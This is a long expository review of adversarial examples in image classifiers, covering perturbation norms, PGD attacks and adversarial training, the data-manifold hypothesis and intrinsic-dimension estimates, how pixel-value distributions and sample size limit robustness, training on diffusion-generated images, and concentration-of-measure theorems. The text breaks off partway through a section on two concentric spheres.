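# Data distributions, the data manifold and adversarial examples

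## Adversarial examples, data distributions and the manifold hypothesis

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled correctly, and changed the pixels by amounts that a person can hardly see. AlexNet then labelled the altered pictures as ostriches.

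Most researchers since then have looked for the cause in the network or its training. Fewer have studied the data, asking how its distribution affects how easy a classifier is to fool, and whether the altered inputs still lie among natural inputs or have moved to a part of the input space where no natural inputs occur. Nearly all of the evidence concerns image classifiers.

### Budgets, norms and robust accuracy

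Any definition of adversarial examples needs a limit on the change to the input, because otherwise an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and is measured with a norm, which gives the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change across all pixels.

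A small example shows why the norm matters. A linear classifier takes a greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the products and answers "cat" if the total is positive. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain picture of a cat scores +0.5. An attacker lowers each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount, which is two or three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but the 10,000 changes together lower it by 1, to −0.5, so the classifier no longer answers "cat". The total change to the image has size 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm and size 1 in the ℓ2 norm. If the attacker had raised or lowered each pixel at random by the same amount, the score would typically have moved by about 0.01,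 a hundredth as far.

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly when nobody attacks it. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack found within the budget. Later attacks may be stronger, so measured robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit on the true value.

With a deep network nobody can read the best change off the weights, and the attacker has to search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the budget and computes how the model's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, responds to each pixel. It takes a small step that raises the loss, returns to the nearest permitted point if the step has overshot the budget, and repeats. For an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

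xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where L is the loss, θ the model's parameters, y the true label, α the step size and Π the return to the budget.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the case for treating PGD as a yardstick. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This suggests, though it does not prove, that other attacks using the gradient would find little that PGD misses. They also used PGD for adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated along the way. In symbols, the aim is

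min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of permitted changes and D is the data distribution. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, their best networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

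### What counts as a mistake

"Gets it wrong" can mean several things. Write h(x) for the model's answer on an input x, c(x) for the true label, and x′ for the altered input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in the literature, each of which compares h(x′) with something else:

- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The model's answer differs from the one it gave before.
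- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The model fails to recover the label of the original input.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The model is wrong about the altered input itself.

If small changes never alter the true label, so that c(x′) = c(x), the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. If the model also classifies the original input correctly, all three definitions agree. Barely visible changes to correctly classified photographs meet both conditions, so the definitions are interchangeable in most work on images.

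In other cases the gap can be large. Diochnos and colleagues studied a case where inputs are random strings of bits and the true rule is that certain bits must all be 1. Suppose the true rule involves 2 bits and the model has learned a rule with 20. By their formulas, an attacker must flip about 10 bits on average to change the model's answer, but never more than 3 to reach a string on which the model is wrong. The prediction-change definition therefore makes this model look far more robust than it is. A flawless model has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, but the other two definitions can make it look vulnerable, because an attacker can "succeed" by altering the input until its true label changes. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason. With images, the usual convention is to keep ε small enough that the true label doesn't change,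 and to call x′ adversarial if the model misclassifies it.

### The data manifold

A data distribution is the probability distribution from which inputs and their labels are drawn. Its support is the region where inputs can occur. A 100 × 100 greyscale image is a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, and a point picked at random from that space almost always looks like television static. Natural images must therefore fill only a tiny part of the space.

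The manifold hypothesis is that high-dimensional data "tend to lie near a low dimensional manifold" (*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, 2013). A manifold is a possibly curved surface that looks flat from close up. For example, if photographs of a single object vary only in lighting and camera position, they can differ in just a handful of ways, however many pixels each has. Physical constraints like these are the usual reason to expect low dimension.

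The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates, the intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions along the manifold, and the codimension is the difference between the two. A sheet of paper in a room has intrinsic dimension 2, ambient dimension 3 and codimension 1. An off-manifold perturbation moves an input away from the manifold. An on-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified input that stays on the manifold and keeps its true label.

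Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call the hypothesis controversial for natural images, but repeat two arguments for it. Every image has close neighbours that one can reach by small adjustments of contrast or brightness, and random pixels almost never form a meaningful picture. They then tried to measure the dimension by looking at distances between neighbours. If data fill a line evenly, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a surface the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵈ. The distances from a point to its nearest neighbours therefore carry an estimate of d:

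d(x) ≈ [ (1/(k−1)) · Σⱼ log( Tₖ(x) / Tⱼ(x) ) ]⁻¹

Here Tⱼ(x) is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. Pope and colleagues combined the local estimates across a dataset by averaging their inverses and inverting the result.

With k between 3 and 20, Pope and colleagues estimated a dimension of 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values per image. To test the method, they used an image generator that turns 128 numbers into a picture and fixed all but 10 of those numbers. The resulting set of pictures can have at most 10 dimensions, and the estimates settled around 10. They acknowledge that this test shows the method can handle complicated images but cannot show that natural images lie on a manifold.

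Other methods sometimes give very different estimates. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) puts natural images at about 10 dimensions by one measure and about 24 by another. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026), estimates from four variants of one approach range from about 16 to 34 for the birds in CIFAR-10, and from about 22 to 59 for the butterflies in ImageNet. Estimates differ most for MNIST. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, about ten times the figures of Pope and colleagues. These estimates come from diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise. The same paper refers to later work that found that the neighbour-distance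 method severely underestimates dimension.

The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but the codimension is large under every estimate. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, which leaves more than 600 directions off the manifold even at the highest estimate, and an ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 pixel values. An attacker therefore has far more directions that leave the manifold than directions that stay on it.

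A single smooth sheet is probably too simple a model as well. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) replaces it with a collection of disjoint manifolds, each with its own dimension. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) summarises evidence suggesting that images of one class share a connected region, while different classes lie apart. If so, any continuous path from a cat image to a dog image has to leave the manifold. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) adds a term for the manifold's "thickness", since real data need not lie exactly on a surface. If the manifold is thick, being on or off it is a matter of degree, which makes it harder to say whether a tiny adversarial change leaves it.

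### The first explanations

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples with a general-purpose optimiser that searched for the smallest change leading to a chosen wrong label. (Biggio and co-workers independently demonstrated the same fragility in 2013, according to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021).) On MNIST, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a typical size of 1 per pixel made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% accuracy. Since the adversarial changes were much smaller than the noise, their direction must explain the greater damage.

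The altered images also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained separate networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network from one half caused only 5.9% errors in a network from the other half. When they enlarged the changes to a size of 0.1, the errors rose to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of equal size. Networks with no training images in common thus shared some blind spots, an early hint that these depend partly on the data. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the structure of these blind spots is connected to the data distribution "in a non-obvious way".

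Their tentative explanation was that adversarial examples form low-probability "pockets" that almost never appear in a test set but are so densely scattered that one lies near virtually every test image. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the comparison with a classifier that should tell positive numbers from negative ones but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn from a continuous distribution is rational with probability zero, so the classifier passes every test, yet there is an error arbitrarily close to every number. The analogy shows that near-perfect test accuracy can coexist with errors everywhere, but it doesn't explain why a trained network would learn such a strange rule.

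In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets and attributed them to linearity instead. They used the same argument as the calculation with the cat. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, a change of ε per input can move the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. They argued that modern networks behave linearly enough for this to apply, so a single step in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, the "fast gradient sign method", should be enough for an attack. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it caused a deep network to misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. It also raised the error rate of a purely linear model that separated 3s from 7s from 1.6%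 to 99%. When they followed the attack direction further, they found broad continuous stretches of misclassified inputs rather than scattered pockets.

That finding is strong evidence against the rational-number picture. The positive claim about linearity has weaker support. A network built from standard piecewise-linear units divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version fell in different regions, and that the network was markedly less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. This refutes the strict version of the claim. A looser version, in which many small effects add up across several regions, may survive, but it explains less.

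Goodfellow and colleagues also briefly discussed the manifold. They gave 10,000 images of pure noise to a network trained on MNIST, and in 98.35% of cases it assigned some digit a probability above one half. They concluded that such models behave sensibly only on "a very thin manifold encompassing the training data". But the noise images are far from any digit, while an adversarial example is very close to one, so the experiment leaves open whether the small step in an attack leaves the manifold. Later researchers tried to measure this directly.

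### Why the distribution moved to the centre

Part of the reason is in the formula of Mądry and colleagues. Robust error is an average over the data distribution D, so the same classifier can be robust under one distribution and vulnerable under another. While clean error counts only mistakes on natural inputs, robust error also counts mistakes anywhere within ε of them, including at points where no natural input ever falls and training gave the model no guidance. A network can therefore have nearly perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

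Whether a change counts as small also depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues could use ε = 0.25 on MNIST because its pixels are essentially either ink or blank paper, and people could still read the altered digits easily. For an ImageNet photograph they used 0.007. If two inputs from different classes are less than 2ε apart, some altered input lies within ε of both, and no classifier can give it both labels.

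Defences also rely on assumptions about the data distribution, which are often unstated. Adversarial training gives each altered input the label of the original, which is correct only if the classes are further apart than the perturbation budget. Methods that discard some of the input's dimensions assume that the useful information is in the rest. Others assume that an input in a low-density region is a sign of an attack.

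Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, surveyed this literature. They screened 4,359 papers from leading venues and kept 77 that study how properties of the data affect robustness, or that change those properties to improve or weaken it. About 44% of the papers dealt with the same kind of attack but concentrated on features, models or training algorithms. The 77 papers cover eight properties of data:

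| Property | Meaning | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | Size of the training set | Robust models need more samples than merely accurate ones |
| Dimensionality | Number of input features | High dimension raises the number of samples needed |
| Type of distribution | For instance, a mixture of Gaussians | Some types need far fewer samples than others |
| Density | How close together the samples of a class lie | Dense classes go with higher robust accuracy |
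| Concentration | How fast the error region grows as it expands | High concentration rules out robustness |
| Separation | Distance between classes | Greater distance helps |
| Label quality | Wrong or coarse labels | Mislabelled samples matter; finer classes may help |
| Domain-specific | For instance, how rapidly pixel values vary across an image | Training images with varied frequencies help |

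These findings call for some caution because, as Xiong and colleagues note, most of the experiments use only images, most of the proofs use very simple artificial distributions, and most papers vary one property at a time. In real data, the properties change together. For example, removing dimensions can also bring the classes closer to each other.

Whether a robust classifier can exist and whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold are related questions, but answering one does not settle the other. The first depends on the distribution, the norm and the perturbation budget, and for some distributions theorems show that no model can be robust. The second depends on the points a particular attack produces against a particular network. If inputs are spread evenly over a whole sphere and the attacker must stay on it, every altered input remains in the support, yet adversarial examples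 may still be unavoidable. In other cases, the classes can be far enough apart that a perfectly robust classifier exists, while the trained network fails just off the manifold. Testing whether attacks leave the manifold is hard for natural images because nobody has a description of their manifold. Researchers instead use an approximation, such as a generative model trained to imitate the data distribution, and errors in that approximation limit how reliable their results can be.

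## How the distribution of pixel values changes achievable robustness

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are almost equally easy for an ordinary classifier, with best clean accuracies that differ by less than three percentage points. The networks of Mądry and colleagues did far worse under attack on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, even though the attack could change each pixel by only 8/255 on CIFAR-10, roughly a tenth of the 0.3 allowed on MNIST.

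Photographs differ from handwritten digits in many ways, so comparing the two can't show what makes CIFAR-10 harder. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, isolated one difference, the distribution of pixel values. They changed only this distribution, keeping each dataset's pictures and labels, and then trained and tested new models on the altered data.

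### Why an invertible change can destroy robustness

Re-encoding every image with an invertible map T doesn't change the best possible clean error, because a classifier for the new images can undo T and then apply the best classifier for the old ones. But the best possible robust error can change, because T can change the distances between images. For example, if T halves the contrast of every image, any two images end up half as far apart. An attacker with the same budget ε can then do as much damage as a budget of 2ε allowed on the old images.

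Ding and colleagues give an example in which the effect is extreme. Inputs have d pixels and spread evenly over all combinations of values between 0 and 1. In one version the label depends on a single pixel: it is 1 if that pixel is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. An attacker can succeed only if the pixel is already within ε of 1/2, which has probability 2ε. In the other version the label is 1 if the sum of all pixels is above d/2. Now the attacker can use every pixel, and the robust error of the best classifier is at least

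1 − 1/(4dε²)

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If the inputs are uniformly distributed and ε = 8/255, the robust error is about 6% when one pixel decides the label and at least 92% when the sum of all the values does. The best classifier has zero clean error in both cases, and an invertible map that preserves the uniform distribution can turn one problem into the other.

The true figure for the sum is higher than 92%. The proof uses a variance of 1/4 for each pixel, but a value spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of only 1/12. The sum of 3,072 such values has a standard deviation of 16. The attacker can shift this sum by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, which is six standard deviations and enough to push practically every input across the boundary.

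Images with uniformly distributed pixels look like static, so the example proves that such a collapse is possible but is little guide to photographs. General concentration bounds for the cube also limit how robust an accurate classifier can be on uniform inputs, but real data can allow much more robustness. Ding and colleagues rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 and trained a network with a method that also certifies robustness, by proving that no attack within the allowed perturbation size can raise the error rate above a stated bound. On the rounded digits, the certified robust error was 3.00%, with a clean accuracy of 97.65%. On the original digits, the same method gave a certified robust error of 37.70%.

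This gap probably exaggerates the real difference. A certified error is an upper bound on the robust error, and the bound may be looser for images with grey pixels. When another network was trained adversarially and attacked with PGD, its robust error was 1.9% on the rounded digits and 4.9% on the originals.

### The same pictures with different pixel values

Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, while CIFAR-10 pixels take values across the whole range. Ding and colleagues made each dataset's pixel values more like the other's. To make MNIST less binary, they blurred each digit by averaging neighbouring pixels, then kept the larger of the blurred and original values at each pixel. This leaves the stroke intact and gives it a grey edge. Ordinarily trained networks kept about 99% clean accuracy on all versions. The robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks, at ε = 0.3,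 fell from 98.1% on digits with pixels rounded to black or white to 95.1% on the originals and 83.1% with the strongest blur.

They made CIFAR-10 more binary by "saturating" it, which pushes each pixel value x away from mid-grey:

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image is unchanged. A pixel of 0.6 becomes about 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16, and as p goes to infinity every pixel becomes either 0 or 1. Values of p below 2 pull pixels towards grey.

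| Saturation level p | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

The most informative row is p = 16, where ordinary training loses only about two points of clean accuracy, so the images still contain nearly everything a classifier needs. But robust accuracy is 36 points higher than on the original images, and the model would make almost all of the remaining errors even without an attack. Beyond p = 16, the images lose information and clean accuracy falls too. From the original images to full saturation, robust accuracy rises from 43.2% to 79.7%, while the clean accuracy of the same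 adversarially trained models drops from 85.4% to 80.0%.

The saturation experiment is about what kind of data is easy to classify robustly. Saturation doesn't work as a defence for ordinary photographs, because in practice an attacker would alter the photograph before saturation, whereas in the experiment the attacker alters the image afterwards. At p = 16, saturation turns pixel values of 0.49 and 0.51 into 0.19 and 0.81, so it would greatly enlarge a change of five brightness steps.

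Much milder changes to pixel values also affect robustness. Gamma correction, a routine adjustment of exposure, replaces each pixel x by x^γ. As γ varied between 0.6 and 1.4, the clean accuracy of ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, but both the clean and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely. The same training method could therefore perform quite differently on photographs of the same objects taken under different lighting.

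A dataset can also be harder to classify but easier to defend. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing, which Ding and colleagues reduced to binary outlines with an edge detector. Ordinary networks were less accurate on the outlines (88.3%) than on the original pictures (92.7%), but adversarially trained networks had a higher robust accuracy on the outlines (86.6% against 65.3%).

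### Four explanations that fall short

Saturated pixels lie at or near 0 or 1, the limits of the valid range, so an attacker can move them only inwards. This halves the room for changing each one. Across an image's 3,072 pixel values the halvings multiply, and the volume of permitted changes is typically smaller by a factor of about 2²⁹⁸⁸ for fully saturated CIFAR-10 than for the original. To test whether this protects the model, Ding and colleagues let the attack leave the valid range. This barely helped the attack. Robust accuracy fell from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully saturated images and from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original images.

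Saturation also pushes images of different classes further apart, and across the datasets robust accuracy tended to be higher where this distance was greater. But distance alone doesn't determine robust accuracy. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of original and rounded MNIST until the distance between classes matched that of a blurred version. Robust accuracy was then 91.3% on the blurred digits, 94.6% on the lower-contrast originals and 98.6% on the lower-contrast rounded digits. One weakness of this test is that they measured distance in the ℓ2 norm although the attack was limited in ℓ∞. They had little choice, because the ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel, which is nearly always close to 1.

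Network size does not seem to explain why some datasets are less robust than others. On MNIST, widening the network beyond its standard size brought little or no further gain. On CIFAR-10, a fourfold widening raised robust accuracy on the training images from 50.4% to 90.3% but lowered it on test images from 45.5% to 43.2%, because the larger network had memorised how to resist attacks on particular training images.

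On the MNIST variants, robust accuracy rose with more training images but levelled off at about 27,000, and the blurred versions remained less robust than the others. On the CIFAR-10 variants, robust accuracy was still rising when the whole training set was in use. Ding and colleagues said they had no definitive explanation, and they did not examine whether their changes strengthen or erase faint patterns that networks use and people overlook. The CIFAR-10 result does suggest that a shortage of data is part of the problem there, as a theoretical analysis had proposed a year earlier.

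### How many samples robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared two artificial distributions on which a single labelled example is enough for good clean accuracy. In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = y · θ* + σ · z

Here θ* is an unknown vector of length √d, so its d entries are typically of size 1. z is Gaussian noise, and σ can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). In high dimensions each coordinate is mostly noise, but together they reveal the class.

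A linear classifier can learn from one example (x₁, y₁) by using w = y₁x₁ as its weights and predicting the sign of the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩. The signal contributes about d to the size of this sum. The noise typically contributes about σ²√d, which is a small fraction of d for the permitted values of σ, so the classifier gets at least 99% of new inputs right.

As with the cat picture, an attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Most of each weight is noise of size σ, so that sum is about σd. The attack wins once εσd exceeds d, which for the largest σ happens when ε is only about d^(−1/4). The remedy is to average n examples, which shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√n. The attack then fails if n is larger than about ε²σ², or

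n ≈ ε²√d

up to a constant. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this number is enough for ε up to 1/4. They also prove that no learning method of any kind can manage with far fewer. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error is almost 1/2, which is no better than giving the same answer every time. The theorems leave the constants open, so they can't say how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need. They do show that the requirement grows with dimension while the requirement for clean accuracy stays at one example.

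The proof of the lower limit also produces an attack. Given n samples, the best estimate of θ* is some vector, and if n is small all its entries are small. The attacker subtracts this vector from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Given what the samples reveal, both classes then follow the same distribution, and no classifier can separate them. The same two changes thus defeat every model trained on those samples, which gives a simple picture of why adversarial examples carry over between models. (It doesn't cover the networks of Szegedy and colleagues that had no training images in common.)

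In the Bernoulli model, every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1, and θ*ᵢ is now also +1 or −1. Each coordinate agrees with y·θ*ᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ can be as small as about d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for clean accuracy. Linear classifiers again need a number of samples that grows roughly with √d to become robust, and they can resist only budgets below about 3τ. A non-linear classifier can avoid both limits by first replacing every coordinate with +1 if it is zero or more and −1 otherwise. If the attacker's budget ε is below 1, no coordinate can be pushed across zero, so this thresholding restores the original input exactly, and one example is enough for a robust error of at most 1%.

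Thresholding works because the data leave a wide gap between the two possible values. Gaussian data have no such gap, and the lower limit for the Gaussian model also applies to methods that use thresholding. Schmidt and colleagues found the same pattern on real images. When they replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds, the network needed far fewer samples to become robust. At ε = 0.1, its robustness was close to the best of the time, even without adversarial training. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

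The gap between pixel values also explains much of what Ding and colleagues found. When they shrank the contrast of rounded MNIST, the two pixel values were still at least 0.79 apart, more than twice the budget of 0.3, so a threshold at mid-grey could still undo any attack. Blurring fills the gap with grey pixels, and saturation opens a gap. This explains why the distance between classes predicted robustness poorly, though it doesn't predict how much robustness a given amount of grey will remove.

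A distribution can therefore prevent robustness in two ways. When the sum of uniform pixels decides the label, no accurate classifier is robust, however much data it learns from. In the Gaussian model a robust classifier exists, but a small sample isn't enough to find it. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Schmidt and colleagues fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. This gap is evidence of a data shortage. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with many fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

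### Training on generated images

If a shortage of training images limits robustness, a generative model can supply more. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained classifiers on a mixture of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a diffusion model. Robust accuracy rose from 53.1% to 60.6%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.0%. Earlier work that added real photographs had reached a robust accuracy of 59.53%.

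Robust accuracy depended heavily on the type of generator. Adding images from StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (an older kind of image generator), gave 52.5% robust accuracy, slightly below the result without generated images. In another test, Sehwag and colleagues trained a smaller network on a million generated images and no real ones. It reached 53.1% robust accuracy on real test images when the generator was the diffusion model, and between 32.4% and 45.0% with six other generators. The same network trained on the 50,000 real images reached 48.7%.

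They offer a theorem about when robustness carries over from generated to real images. Let Rob(h, D) be the average distance from an input drawn from D to the nearest point that the classifier h gets wrong. For a real distribution D and a generated one D̃ with the same class proportions,

|Rob(h, D̃) − Rob(h, D)| ≤ W(D, D̃)

where W is the conditional Wasserstein distance: the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the images of each class to turn one distribution into the other. The reason is simple. If two images of the same class are a distance r apart, their distances to the nearest error can differ by at most r.

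W is hard to compute from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues used a substitute. They trained networks to tell real from generated images while an attacker altered both, and measured how fast the networks' accuracy fell as the attacker was allowed larger changes. Without an attacker, even a four-layer network could identify images from every generator almost perfectly. With tiny changes allowed, the diffusion images became nearly indistinguishable from real ones, while those from the other generators stayed recognisable under larger changes. This measure ranked all seven generators in order of their usefulness for robust training, whereas the usual score for image quality put StyleGAN first.

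Generated images help even though the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 pictures as the classifier. Presumably it fills the space between those pictures with plausible new ones, which helps robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. But on a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 pixel images, Sehwag and colleagues gained only 0.3 points.

Later work mostly scaled the method up. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model and reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, generated 300 million images and reached 73.71%. That was still the highest confirmed figure in April 2026 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that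 tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its CIFAR-10 entries for ε = 8/255 include:

| Model | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 10 million | 86.68% | 60.27% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

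The rise isn't due to generated data alone, because training methods also improved and the last two networks are larger. Another leaderboard entry, a modified version of the top network, scored 75.28% with AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, note that the leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation while classifying, because adaptive attacks often break them. They report further gains from also training the classifier to match the internal representations of a diffusion model.

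Making a model robust still lowers its clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for this budget with ordinary models. The robust models' clean accuracy was on average 12 points below that of the best ordinary model, and about 7.6 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

Improving robustness by adding data also now takes very large amounts of data and computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with certified robustness, cites measurements in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. It still lists the result of Bartoldson and colleagues as the best against actual attacks. They trained many networks of different sizes on generated datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off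 near 90% robust accuracy even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

Some of the remaining error may come from invalid test images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network to three people and to GPT-4, and judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. Some looked convincingly like another class. If people would get all the other test images right, their average accuracy under this attack would be about 90%, close to the level where the curves flatten. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. The study was small, and all three people belonged to the research team, but it suggests that a budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images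 to keep their true labels. A score of 100% on this benchmark may therefore be neither possible nor desirable.

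## Which distributions make adversarial examples unavoidable

The collapse of robustness on uniformly distributed pixels is an example of concentration of measure. In a high-dimensional distribution with this property, nearly all of the probability lies close to any set that holds a sizeable share of it. Researchers have used this property to prove several theorems showing that adversarial examples are unavoidable. Whether these theorems apply to photographs depends on how photographs are distributed, which researchers have tried to measure.

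### How a small error region comes close to every input

Let μ(A) be the probability that an input falls in a set A, and let A_ε be the set of all points within a distance ε of A. The concentration function is

α(ε) = sup { 1 − μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2 }

Suppose a set has at least half of the probability and is enlarged by ε. α(ε) is the largest probability that can remain outside the enlarged set, over all such sets. If α(ε) is tiny even for small ε, the distribution is highly concentrated.

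The error region E of a good classifier has probability p much less than 1/2, so the argument needs two steps.

1. Choose ε₁ so that α(ε₁) is below p. Then at least half of all inputs lie within ε₁ of an error. Otherwise the inputs further away would form a set B with more than half of the probability, and enlarging B by ε₁ would miss less than p. But the enlarged B misses all of E, which has probability p, so this is impossible.
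2. Enlarge the region by a further ε₂. Since it now starts with at least half of the probability, at most α(ε₂) of the inputs are still more than ε₁ + ε₂ away from an error.

For inputs spread evenly over the cube of all possible images, with ℓ2 distances, α(ε) is at most e^(−πε²). If a classifier gets 1% of these inputs wrong, ε₁ is about 1.21. Taking ε₂ to be the same size, at least 99% of inputs are within about 2.42 of an error. This bound doesn't depend on the dimension, but the typical distance between two random inputs grows with the square root of the dimension. That typical distance is about 23 for 32 × 32 colour images and about 158 for images with as many pixel values as an ImageNet photograph.

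The argument depends only on the size of the error region, not its shape, so a different architecture or training method can't help unless it also reduces the error rate.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this effect on data with a known distribution. Each input is a point with 500 coordinates. Half of the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A simple rule that compares the point's distance from the centre with a threshold such as 1.15 classifies every point correctly.

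They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it then classified 20 million new points without error. To attack it, they used a version of PGD that rescales the point after every step to keep its distance from the centre the same. The attacked point therefore stays on its sphere and keeps its true label. The attack still found errors, on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the other sphere is 0.3 away, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart. Since the spheres are the data manifold here, these errors are on-manifold adversarial examples.

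Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every classifier on this dataset. Let μ(E) be the error rate on the inner sphere and d(E) the average distance from a point on it to the nearest error. In n dimensions, d(E) is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n

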